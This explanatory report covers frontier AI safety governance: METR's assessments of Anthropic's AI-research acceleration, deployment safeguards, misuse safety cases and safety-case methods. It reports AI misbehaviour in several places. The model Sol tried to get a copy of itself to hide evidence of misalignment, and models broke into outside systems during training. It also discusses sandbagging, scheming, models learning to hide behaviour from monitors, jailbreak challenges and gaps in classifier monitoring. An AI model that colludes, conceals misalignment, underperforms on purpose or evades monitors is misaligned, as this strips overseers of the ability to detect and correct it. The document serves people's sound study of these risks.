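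METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. The incidents OpenAI disclosed included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic pursuit of power. A future model with far fewer visible faults might worry METR more, because the model might have learned to hide them. A clean test record would therefore be ambiguous, and METR says that resolving the ambiguity takes deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers don't get in an ordinary evaluation before release.

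### Anthropic's research threshold: the February argument

One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI research is to double the pace of progress, which no set of tasks can measure directly.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that research automated by Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, namely Anthropic's own research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how its staff used the model.

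In May METR found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It thought the survey showed little about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

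The gap in Anthropic's logic was probably more serious than the flaws in the survey. Anthropic had argued that its models could not fully automate research, but AI might greatly speed up research while people still did part of the work. METR thought this could contribute to the same danger.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. As far as anyone can tell, Anthropic was right about the risk, but some of the evidence that made its conclusion convincing arrived after the model was in use.

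### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered its models up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production systems. The company's task-based tests were saturated, so it also looked at leading indicators, or early signs of a change in pace. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public these indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

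METR also read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic sounded less sure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration there was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

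Both descriptions fit 1.97, but no one could measure Anthropic's pace to within 2%, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 was too small to be meaningful. The public wording hid how close the company was to the threshold. This doesn't establish that Anthropic had crossed it by July. METR called that plausible, while Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

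### METR's measurement in November

METR published a fuller investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied Anthropic's benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

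Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast.

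| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 times | Leading indicators |
| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97 times | One of those indicators |
| METR's main benchmark analysis, November | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same index under other assumptions |
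| METR's analysis with every developer's models | 1.4 times | A wider set of models |
| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it | Benchmarks, interviews and evidence that Anthropic redacted |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 makes the main estimate look firmer than it is because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

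The baselines also differ, because METR compared the past year with a particular stretch of Anthropic's history, while the policy calls for comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, so part of the increase may be a recovery. A doubling on METR's measure may therefore not count as a doubling under the policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

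### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR's tentative answer was about 80% by October 2026, with other causes playing a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. The interviews were less clear. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

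In informal polls on Slack, where employees voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It is at least not inconsistent with a twofold speedup overall. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. In a simple model, progress on algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on the computing power for experiments:

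progress = √(labour × computing power)

With computing power held fixed, two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. That is close to the employees' figure of 12, but the inputs are so rough that the match may be luck. The reasons for distrusting Anthropic's seemingly reassuring survey in February apply equally to an alarming poll in October.

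However, the computing power for experiments has not stayed fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive. After accounting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI. This does not contradict METR's finding, which concerns computing power for training rather than experiments.

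Tadepalli's model gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and computing power an exponent of 0.45. Suppose AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles computing power, so that progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have multiplied progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, which is 46% of the gain. The extra computing power alone would have multiplied it by 2^0.45, or 1.37, which leaves 63% of the gain to labour. The share credited to AI therefore depends partly on which input is counted first, because each makes the other more useful. The policy's test is only whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and either figure could meet it.

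### Three filings in sixteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. It filed the first version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Zinner, who compared the successive versions, quotes a warning from that version that Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November, Anthropic added that this had already happened and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

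Eight days later, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Zinner, Anthropic now told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. It also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The day before, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

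The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Anthropic may also have erred towards disclosure because investors can sue over risks that a company leaves out of a prospectus, a concern that would not apply to a blog post.

### Why measurements arrive late

Benchmark scores reflect research that a company has already done. Suppose a lab's score rises by ten points a year, the lab finishes a model every three months, and each model lands up to three points above or below the trend by chance. If the pace then doubles, the next model will be only 2.5 points above the old trend, which could easily be chance. The one after that will be five points above it, and someone might start to believe that progress has sped up. By then six months will have passed, and the lab will have made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

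Outsiders see this even later, because companies use new models internally before releasing them and never release some of them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) traces how the published estimates rose within weeks. Anthropic reported a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later document for a Haiku model, and METR reached 1.9 once it included the latest internal models. Mowshowitz thinks that with only the public models, one could still have argued for a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

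Forecasts avoid some of this delay, and a company that waited for proof might apply its safeguards too late. But forecasts are easy to get wrong. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasts also give outsiders very little to test. METR could recalculate 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, but Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment. According to Zinner, the November filing does not specify which models are behind the determination, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Without a figure and a date, outsiders will not be able to tell later whether the forecast was right.

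## Matching safeguards and release stages to each threshold

Once a company decides that a model has reached a threshold, it has to choose safeguards and decide when they must be working. Anthropic has published the most detail about these choices. It has also disclosed that an internal setting switched off its main safeguard against biological weapons for about 50,000 contractors, and that nobody noticed for eleven months.

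### The stages at which a framework can act

A framework can impose requirements during training, before employees use the model, before a limited release to chosen customers, before general release, or afterwards. The dangers change from one stage to the next.

| Stage | What can go wrong | What Anthropic does |
|---|---|---|
| During training | The model does damage while practising a task, or a thief copies it | Monitors riskier training tasks with a classifier, an AI model that looks for dangerous behaviour |
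| Before internal deployment | The model sabotages the company's work, or an employee misuses it | Holds a short review, and may begin with limited use under tighter controls |
| Before limited release | A customer misuses the model or lets someone else get access | Vets customers who want access without some of the filters |
| Before general release | Anyone with an account can try to misuse the model | Tests the model fully and applies the safeguards its thresholds call for |
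| After release | People find ways round the safeguards | Pays for reports of weaknesses, investigates misuse and issues regular risk reports |

Anthropic added the training classifier only in 2026, after its models had broken into outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built the classifier. It also had to avoid giving the model a reason to evade the new monitoring, because a model that scores worse whenever a monitor flags its behaviour may learn to hide that behaviour instead of stopping.

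OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards against misuse before external release and, in some areas, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. Since September 2025, it has also reviewed one before large-scale internal use of models that reach its levels for AI research.

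### Why public release is too late

A model can do serious harm before the public sees it. Employees may use it through internal tools with fewer restrictions than the product. It may have access to the code that trains its successors, or to the evidence the company will use to judge its safety. If the danger is that AI research speeds up too much, most of the speedup happens inside the company. And a thief can take the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, as soon as they exist.

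A framework that acts only at release does not cover models that are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that Model 2 had not gone through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release.

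Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before employees used it widely, and first limited its use to settings with better controls. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes this but notes that the review was much shorter than one before a public release. It consisted mostly of discussions among the key people involved and relied mainly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz suggests that the main review should perhaps come before widespread internal use, since that may be where the biggest danger is. But a company learns a lot about a model by having employees work with it, so a limited trial is a sensible compromise if the monitoring is good enough to catch problems.

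That monitoring has its own gaps. Each week, Anthropic's researchers read about 50 records of internal use that automated monitors have flagged as the most worrying. A second round of filtering cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but Mowshowitz notes that it also discarded most of the real problems in two kinds of test.

Outsiders may hear about a risky internal model only after employees have started using it. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models it has already analysed. That determination may come some time after the model is in use.

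### ASL-3, a package of safeguards

Developers use two main kinds of safeguards, one against misuse and one against theft of the model's weights. Misuse safeguards depend on security, because a thief can run the stolen model without the company's filters.

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a package of deployment and security safeguards that it first applied in May 2025. Anthropic no longer organises its policy around safety levels, but it still promises protections at least this strong for any model that meets its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons.

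Blocking classifiers provide much of the protection against misuse by checking conversations for help with such weapons and stopping the model from giving it. Anthropic exempts some users after checking that their organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps information secure. It also offers rewards for finding universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards on essentially any request. It pays contractors to watch forums and black markets for signs of them.

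Anthropic plans to extend protections at least this strong to more uses for a model that meets the threshold for new weapons. That threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new wording. Under the old wording, the wider protections might already have been due.

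Classifiers don't stop every attacker. In an early public test, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a protected model, trying to pass eight levels. Four teams passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. A developer therefore needs to know how much work a successful attack takes and whether that is enough to deter the people it is worried about.

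### One model, two kinds of access

In November 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity, which have to apply for it.

This arrangement helps because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask the same question. A filter can't tell identical requests apart, so one strict enough to stop the attacker will also obstruct the researcher. Knowing who is asking sometimes lets the company distinguish them, but it then relies on its own vetting and on every approved customer keeping their access secure.

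The evidence so far is mildly encouraging. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. That case was distillation, or training another model on Claude's answers. However, Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and Fable 5 had relatively few users.

Since Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattack, customers who rely on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards have no threshold to hold the company to.

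### Protecting the weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, set out five levels of security for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| RAND level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and company insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
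| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable agencies |

Anthropic's policy lists its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. Roughly level 4 security appears only in the industry column, for models that could substitute for scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. For itself, Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and work on better security. It describes its goal as protection against "most attackers".

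Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build stronger protections while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. A similar argument applies to theft. A state that wants a frontier model only has to steal one, so securing one company achieves little if a rival has an equally good model that is easier to steal.

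Strong security also slows researchers down. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow the work, and it planned to run some models in isolated systems soon.

The collective argument is reasonable when several companies have similar models, but it is much weaker for the company with the best one, because a thief could not get a comparable model elsewhere. Anthropic partly accepts this. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it commits to requiring a strong safety argument along the lines of the industry column, and to delaying development if necessary. Otherwise, it can fall short of its own recommendation for as long as its rivals do. Mowshowitz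 complains that weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3".

### From red-team results to expected harm

Once a developer can no longer argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability (an inability argument), it has to base its safety case on its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imaginary developer could do this.

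Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team, paid by the developer to attack its safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each member takes. Bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer leaves the red team's accounts open and adds time for each ban they would have received. It bases the added time on a separate test of how hard it is to get a new account.

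Next, experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they will keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed in that time. Safeguards make the same amount of help take longer to get, so more people give up before they succeed. The extra harm is then:

extra harm per year = attempts × harm per success × (average chance of success with the safeguarded model − average chance without any model)

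The numbers here are invented and continue the earlier example, with ten attempts a year, 1,000 deaths per success and a tolerance of 100 extra deaths a year. Suppose the red team needs six weeks to extract the answers that an unrestricted user would work through in a month, and bans add two weeks. Including the month of work itself, a month of useful help now takes about three months. An attacker who spends a year on the project therefore gets only four months' worth of help, which lowers the chance of success from 30% to 9%.

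| How long the attacker keeps trying | Share of attempts | No AI | AI without safeguards | AI with safeguards | Same safeguards, but evading them takes half as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.5% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 8% | 30% | 9% | 15% |
| Average chance of success | | 1% | 5.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Extra deaths a year | | None | 490 | 30 | 130 |

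The safeguards reduce the extra deaths from 490 to 30, well within the tolerance. But if attackers evade them twice as quickly as the red team did, which would be a small error for this kind of estimate, the figure rises to 130 and the safety case fails.

Safeguards can also fail after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold because attackers still needed time to finish their projects, so a developer that strengthened its safeguards or restricted access within one month would act in time. The researchers chose the one-month figure arbitrarily, and they leave open what to do about harms that take only a few days or a few requests.

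Much of the argument rests on expert judgement, including the number of attempts, which the model treats as fixed. The argument also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it provides little reassurance about a well-funded team. Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy and advise caution wherever the conclusion depends heavily on its details. A developer can still use it to see which estimates the conclusion depends on.

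The claim that the safeguards will stay in place looks easier to defend than the others in the case. Clymer and colleagues support it by citing the developer's own procedures and observing that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. At Anthropic, however, the safeguards failed because of something inside the company.

### Eleven months with the filters off

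Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, its blocking classifiers did not run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. As The Next Web explains, a flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use turned off the blocking. It also turned off the logging, so the usual reviews could not have found the problem.

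Anthropic had left outside vendors to vet these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even relatively unskilled attackers. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This is probably right, but staff read only 92 transcripts, so the conclusion depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised the dangerous conversations.

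The gap matters more as evidence about the safety argument. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had rated the risk "very low" without considering the contractors' platforms, and the company has since changed that rating to "low". It also now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. Red-teaming the classifiers would not have revealed this gap, because the classifiers weren't running.

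In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a separate failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a credential that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the contractors had already had access for several weeks. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the one-month limit on a response starts only when the developer identifies the rising risk. Anthropic responded well within that limit, though it was slow to detect the problem.

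### Automated attackers

*Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a comparison that Anthropic completed on 6 October 2026 between an automated red-teaming system and participants in its bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding weaknesses. Both tackled the same eight questions against three generations of biological weapons classifiers, making 24 pairings. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairings and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

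Anthropic aimed to match the participants' collective ability, and it judged its system's findings more substantial overall. The result is strong, although Anthropic designed and judged the test itself and has not yet published the details. The 24 pairings also reuse the same eight questions, so the wins are not independent.

A developer with such a system can find weaknesses sooner and test each new classifier before release. But the result is also a reason to doubt human red teams' estimates of how much effort an attack takes. Attackers who built a comparable system could need far less time than those estimates suggest, and in the invented example, halving the time was enough to make the safety case fail. Anthropic presumably has advantages that outsiders lack, so attackers may not build one soon.

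The system was one of the measures that Anthropic planned to have ready for its AI research threshold. In its roadmap, Anthropic thought it might reach that threshold as soon as early 2027, but in November 2026 it determined that it already had. Another planned measure was a complete record of its critical AI development work, which AI models would search for signs of theft or sabotage. When Anthropic updated its roadmap in October, the target date for this record was 1 January 2027, though neither this goal nor the others are binding.

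## Building the safety case

By this stage a developer has test results and a set of safeguards, and it has to use them to show that the system is safe enough. It describes the system and how people will use it, states the main claim, and breaks that claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. Then it lists the reasons the argument might be wrong, judges how much confidence remains, and names the changes that would void the case.

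### Fixing the system and the claim

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers praised the case's clear structure but could not tell exactly what it covered. The company had not specified whether "the model" included memory, tools and guardrails. The case applied to internal deployment, which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The company also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

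These gaps matter because an argument about one system may not hold for another. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once it has a long memory and can run commands on company servers.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts with the "macrosystem", which consists of the models, the software around them, and the people who review flagged outputs. The developer lists the outcomes it must prevent and defends its assumptions about the setting, for instance that nobody can steal the model's weights. It then divides the macrosystem into parts and assesses each part alone before looking at how they interact. For example, one agent might be able to write code but not approve it, while another has only the reverse ability. Each may be harmless alone, but together they could put a harmful change into use.

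### One small case in two notations

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) notation, the top claim for a new fairground ride might be that no rider will fall out in normal use. The argument divides this claim by the ways a rider could fall, which gives two sub-claims, that the safety bar stays shut and that nobody, however small, slips under it. The operator also needs a side-claim that there is no other way to fall out.

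The evidence for the first sub-claim is a test in which the bar held three times its greatest expected load. The second sub-claim is harder to test directly, so the operator substitutes one that is easier to check, that the attendants turn away anyone below a set height. The evidence for this is the attendants' inspection record. The substitution relies on another side-claim, that height is a good guide to whether the bar will hold someone in. A defeater is a reason a claim might be false or unsupported. One defeater here is that the attendants may stop measuring people on busy evenings.

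Goal structuring notation (GSN) sets out the same case with more kinds of box.

| Part of the case | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| No rider will fall out in normal use | Claim | Goal |
| Consider each way a rider could fall | Argument | Strategy |
| The bar stays shut; nobody slips under it | Claims | Goals |
| There is no other way to fall out | Side-claim | Assumption |
| Why it makes sense to divide the claim this way | Side-claim | Justification |
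| This ride, on level ground, in light wind | Wording of the claim | Context |
| Results of the load test | Evidence | Solution |

GSN is well established in Britain, where about three-quarters of military aircraft had a safety case written in it by 2014, according to Feakins and colleagues. CAE is easier for newcomers to read. In either notation, the side-claims deserve as much attention as the test results. If a seat came off its mount, for example, the top claim would be false even if both sub-claims were true.

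A safety case also needs a rule for handling defeaters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict method called Assurance 2.0. Until someone refutes a defeater or openly accepts it as a remaining doubt, the claim it attacks and every claim above that one count as unsupported. So the operator could not open the ride while the question about busy evenings was unanswered.

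*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the severity of each defeater, the reasons for raising or dismissing it, and the assumptions behind those reasons. These records are most useful for defeaters that a developer dismisses. For example, if the developer decided that skipped checks were unlikely because queues were short, someone should reopen the question when the queues grow.

### Four kinds of argument

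Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe four kinds of argument an AI developer can use, and compare the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, because he is in jail, because he does not steal, or because the head of a security company says it is safe.

An inability argument is that the model, like an infant, could not cause the harm even if nobody restrained it. A restriction argument, which the paper calls "control", is that the model might cause harm if left free, but measures such as monitoring and isolation prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause harm but reliably will not, which requires evidence about its behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

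In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers' judgement that the system is safe. The developer has to show that these advisers judge safety at least as well as human decision-makers and report their judgements honestly. It therefore still needs a trustworthiness argument for the advisers before it can use their advice.

The four arguments can support one another within a single case. According to the paper, developers would likely rely mostly on inability at first, then on restriction, trustworthiness and deference as models became more powerful.

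### The cyber inability case of 2024

In November 2024, developers still relied largely on the argument that their models were not capable enough to pose unacceptable risks, often without spelling it out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could make this inability argument about the cyber risk from releasing a model.

The template divides attacks into known and new kinds. For known kinds, the developer lists threat models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. The developer can then test the easiest ones, because a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. In the worked example, a technically minded person with no security expertise looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure and tries to exploit them. The model must not raise this person's skill to the next level, that of a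 "cybersecurity apprentice".

The stand-in tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. The developer sets the pass mark by measuring how well people at each level do without the model. Suppose non-experts solve 10% of the exercises and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts with the model solve 25%, the claim holds, at least for these exercises.

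The developer then has to defend the test itself. The table simplifies the template's main claims.

| Claim | Support | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has found the threat models that matter | Work by outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| The exercises are a good guide to real attacks | Experiments and expert opinion | The developer may choose exercises that the model does badly on |
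| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Training on examples of the task; outside review of the test records | Attackers may have better tools or better examples |
| The model did not underperform on purpose | The same training; no sudden jumps in ability between models | The training may fail to bring out a hidden ability |
| New kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring after release, with plans to revise the case and take the model offline | Harm may come before the response; the company loses money by shutting the model down |

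The last claim relies on the developer's promise to notice and respond to new kinds of attack. It is not really supported by inability, because nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

Some of the side-claims have no evidence behind them. For example, there is none for the template's assumption that careless testing and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons a test would miss an ability. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether a safety analysis is complete, and suggest that this may be the core challenge for AI safety cases.

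### Why rising capability has weakened it

A developer can rule out the harder threats by testing only the easiest ones as long as the model can't help with the easiest. Once a model can help a non-expert reach the apprentice level, the developer has to rule out each harder threat separately, with harder and more expensive tests. By September 2026, when OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, nobody could have written this case for the strongest models, though a developer could still use it for a much weaker one.

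Before a model reaches that point, the argument depends on a margin of safety. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues recommend showing that a model fails even easier versions of the dangerous task, so that later improvements in how people use it are unlikely to make it dangerous. The margin has to be especially wide for cyberattacks. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers have money to gain and can easily check whether an attack worked, so they can keep improving an AI agent by trial and error, which most audits do not allow for.

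The claim that a model is not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, has also become harder to defend. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could deceive their testers in this way, but testers now have to look for it.

Developers are also trying to remove the inability that the argument depends on. The reviewers of the Gemini case note that situational awareness, and some of the skills that underlie stealth, make a model more useful as a product. They recommend that a safety case based on inability describe the behaviour that would invalidate it.

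Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, adapted the Gemini argument to an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. One challenge they list is that the agent's capabilities may grow during the period a claim is meant to cover. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability arguments will eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems.

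### How much confidence remains

Suppose the top claim is true only if five sub-claims are all true. The developer is 95% sure of each, and they are independent, so that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. Confidence in the top claim is then:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

Each sub-claim looks solid, yet there is nearly one chance in four that at least one is false.

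In 2025, Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence in a small part of the cyber case, the claim that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The company would have to notice the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more and shut the model down within another one. With example figures of 60%, 90% and 80% for these steps, and some further doubt about the reasoning that connects them, confidence in the claim was about 20%. To reach 95%, the company would need to be about 99.3% sure of each of the seven judgements involved, which Barrett and colleagues considered extremely difficult.

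Independence is a strong assumption. The same team and budget might support all three steps, so a staff shortage could delay them all. Sub-claims that share a false assumption can all fail together. How much this matters depends on whether the top claim needs all the sub-claims or only one.

| Five sub-claims, each 95% likely | If independent | If one shared assumption decides them all |
|---|---|---|
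| The top claim needs all five | 77% | 95% |
| Any one of the five is enough | 99.99997% | 95% |

The second row is the dangerous one. If a developer has five reasons to think a model safe, each sufficient alone, but all five depend on the testers having brought out the model's full ability, the developer in effect has only one reason. The developer then appears almost certain to be right but has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong.

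The 95% in the first row can also mislead, because people often estimate each sub-claim while taking the shared assumption for granted. Suppose each of the five sub-claims is 95% likely if the tests brought out the model's full ability, but there is only an 80% chance that they did, and the case fails if they did not. Confidence in the top claim is then 0.8 × 0.77, or 62%.

Doubt about the argument also limits how low a risk the developer can credibly claim. Suppose a developer argues that the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in ten million, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is wrong and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000, which is 500 times the claimed figure and comes almost entirely from the possibility of a mistake in the safety case.

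In these calculations, every extra claim lowers the overall score, so a thorough case can score worse than a vague one that leaves out its assumptions. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts adjust for this by hand, which makes the result more subjective. The individual probabilities are also often guesses. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing a panel of experts with language models, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models could easily all make the same mistake. The figures are more useful for deciding which doubt to work on next than for deciding whether to release a model.

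### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case covers a particular version of a system, used in a particular way, for a limited time. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a new case is due once the system has improved by the equivalent of a year's progress in prompting and supporting software, plus further training with about a tenth of the original computing power. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues propose a fixed period of use, with a reassessment before anyone extends it. Auditors would monitor the system during that period and revoke its approval if new evidence undermined the case.

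A fixed period is easy to enforce, but much can change within it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "living" case, in which the developer ties claims to continuous measurements and compares each new version of the system with the last. For example, if a case claims that classifiers check every conversation, the developer can track the share they actually check. Tracking this might have exposed the gap at Anthropic, where the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months.

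If a developer compares each version only with the one before, risk could gradually rise, as it can when companies compare their models only with their rivals'. The developer should also compare each version with the one the original safety case covered.

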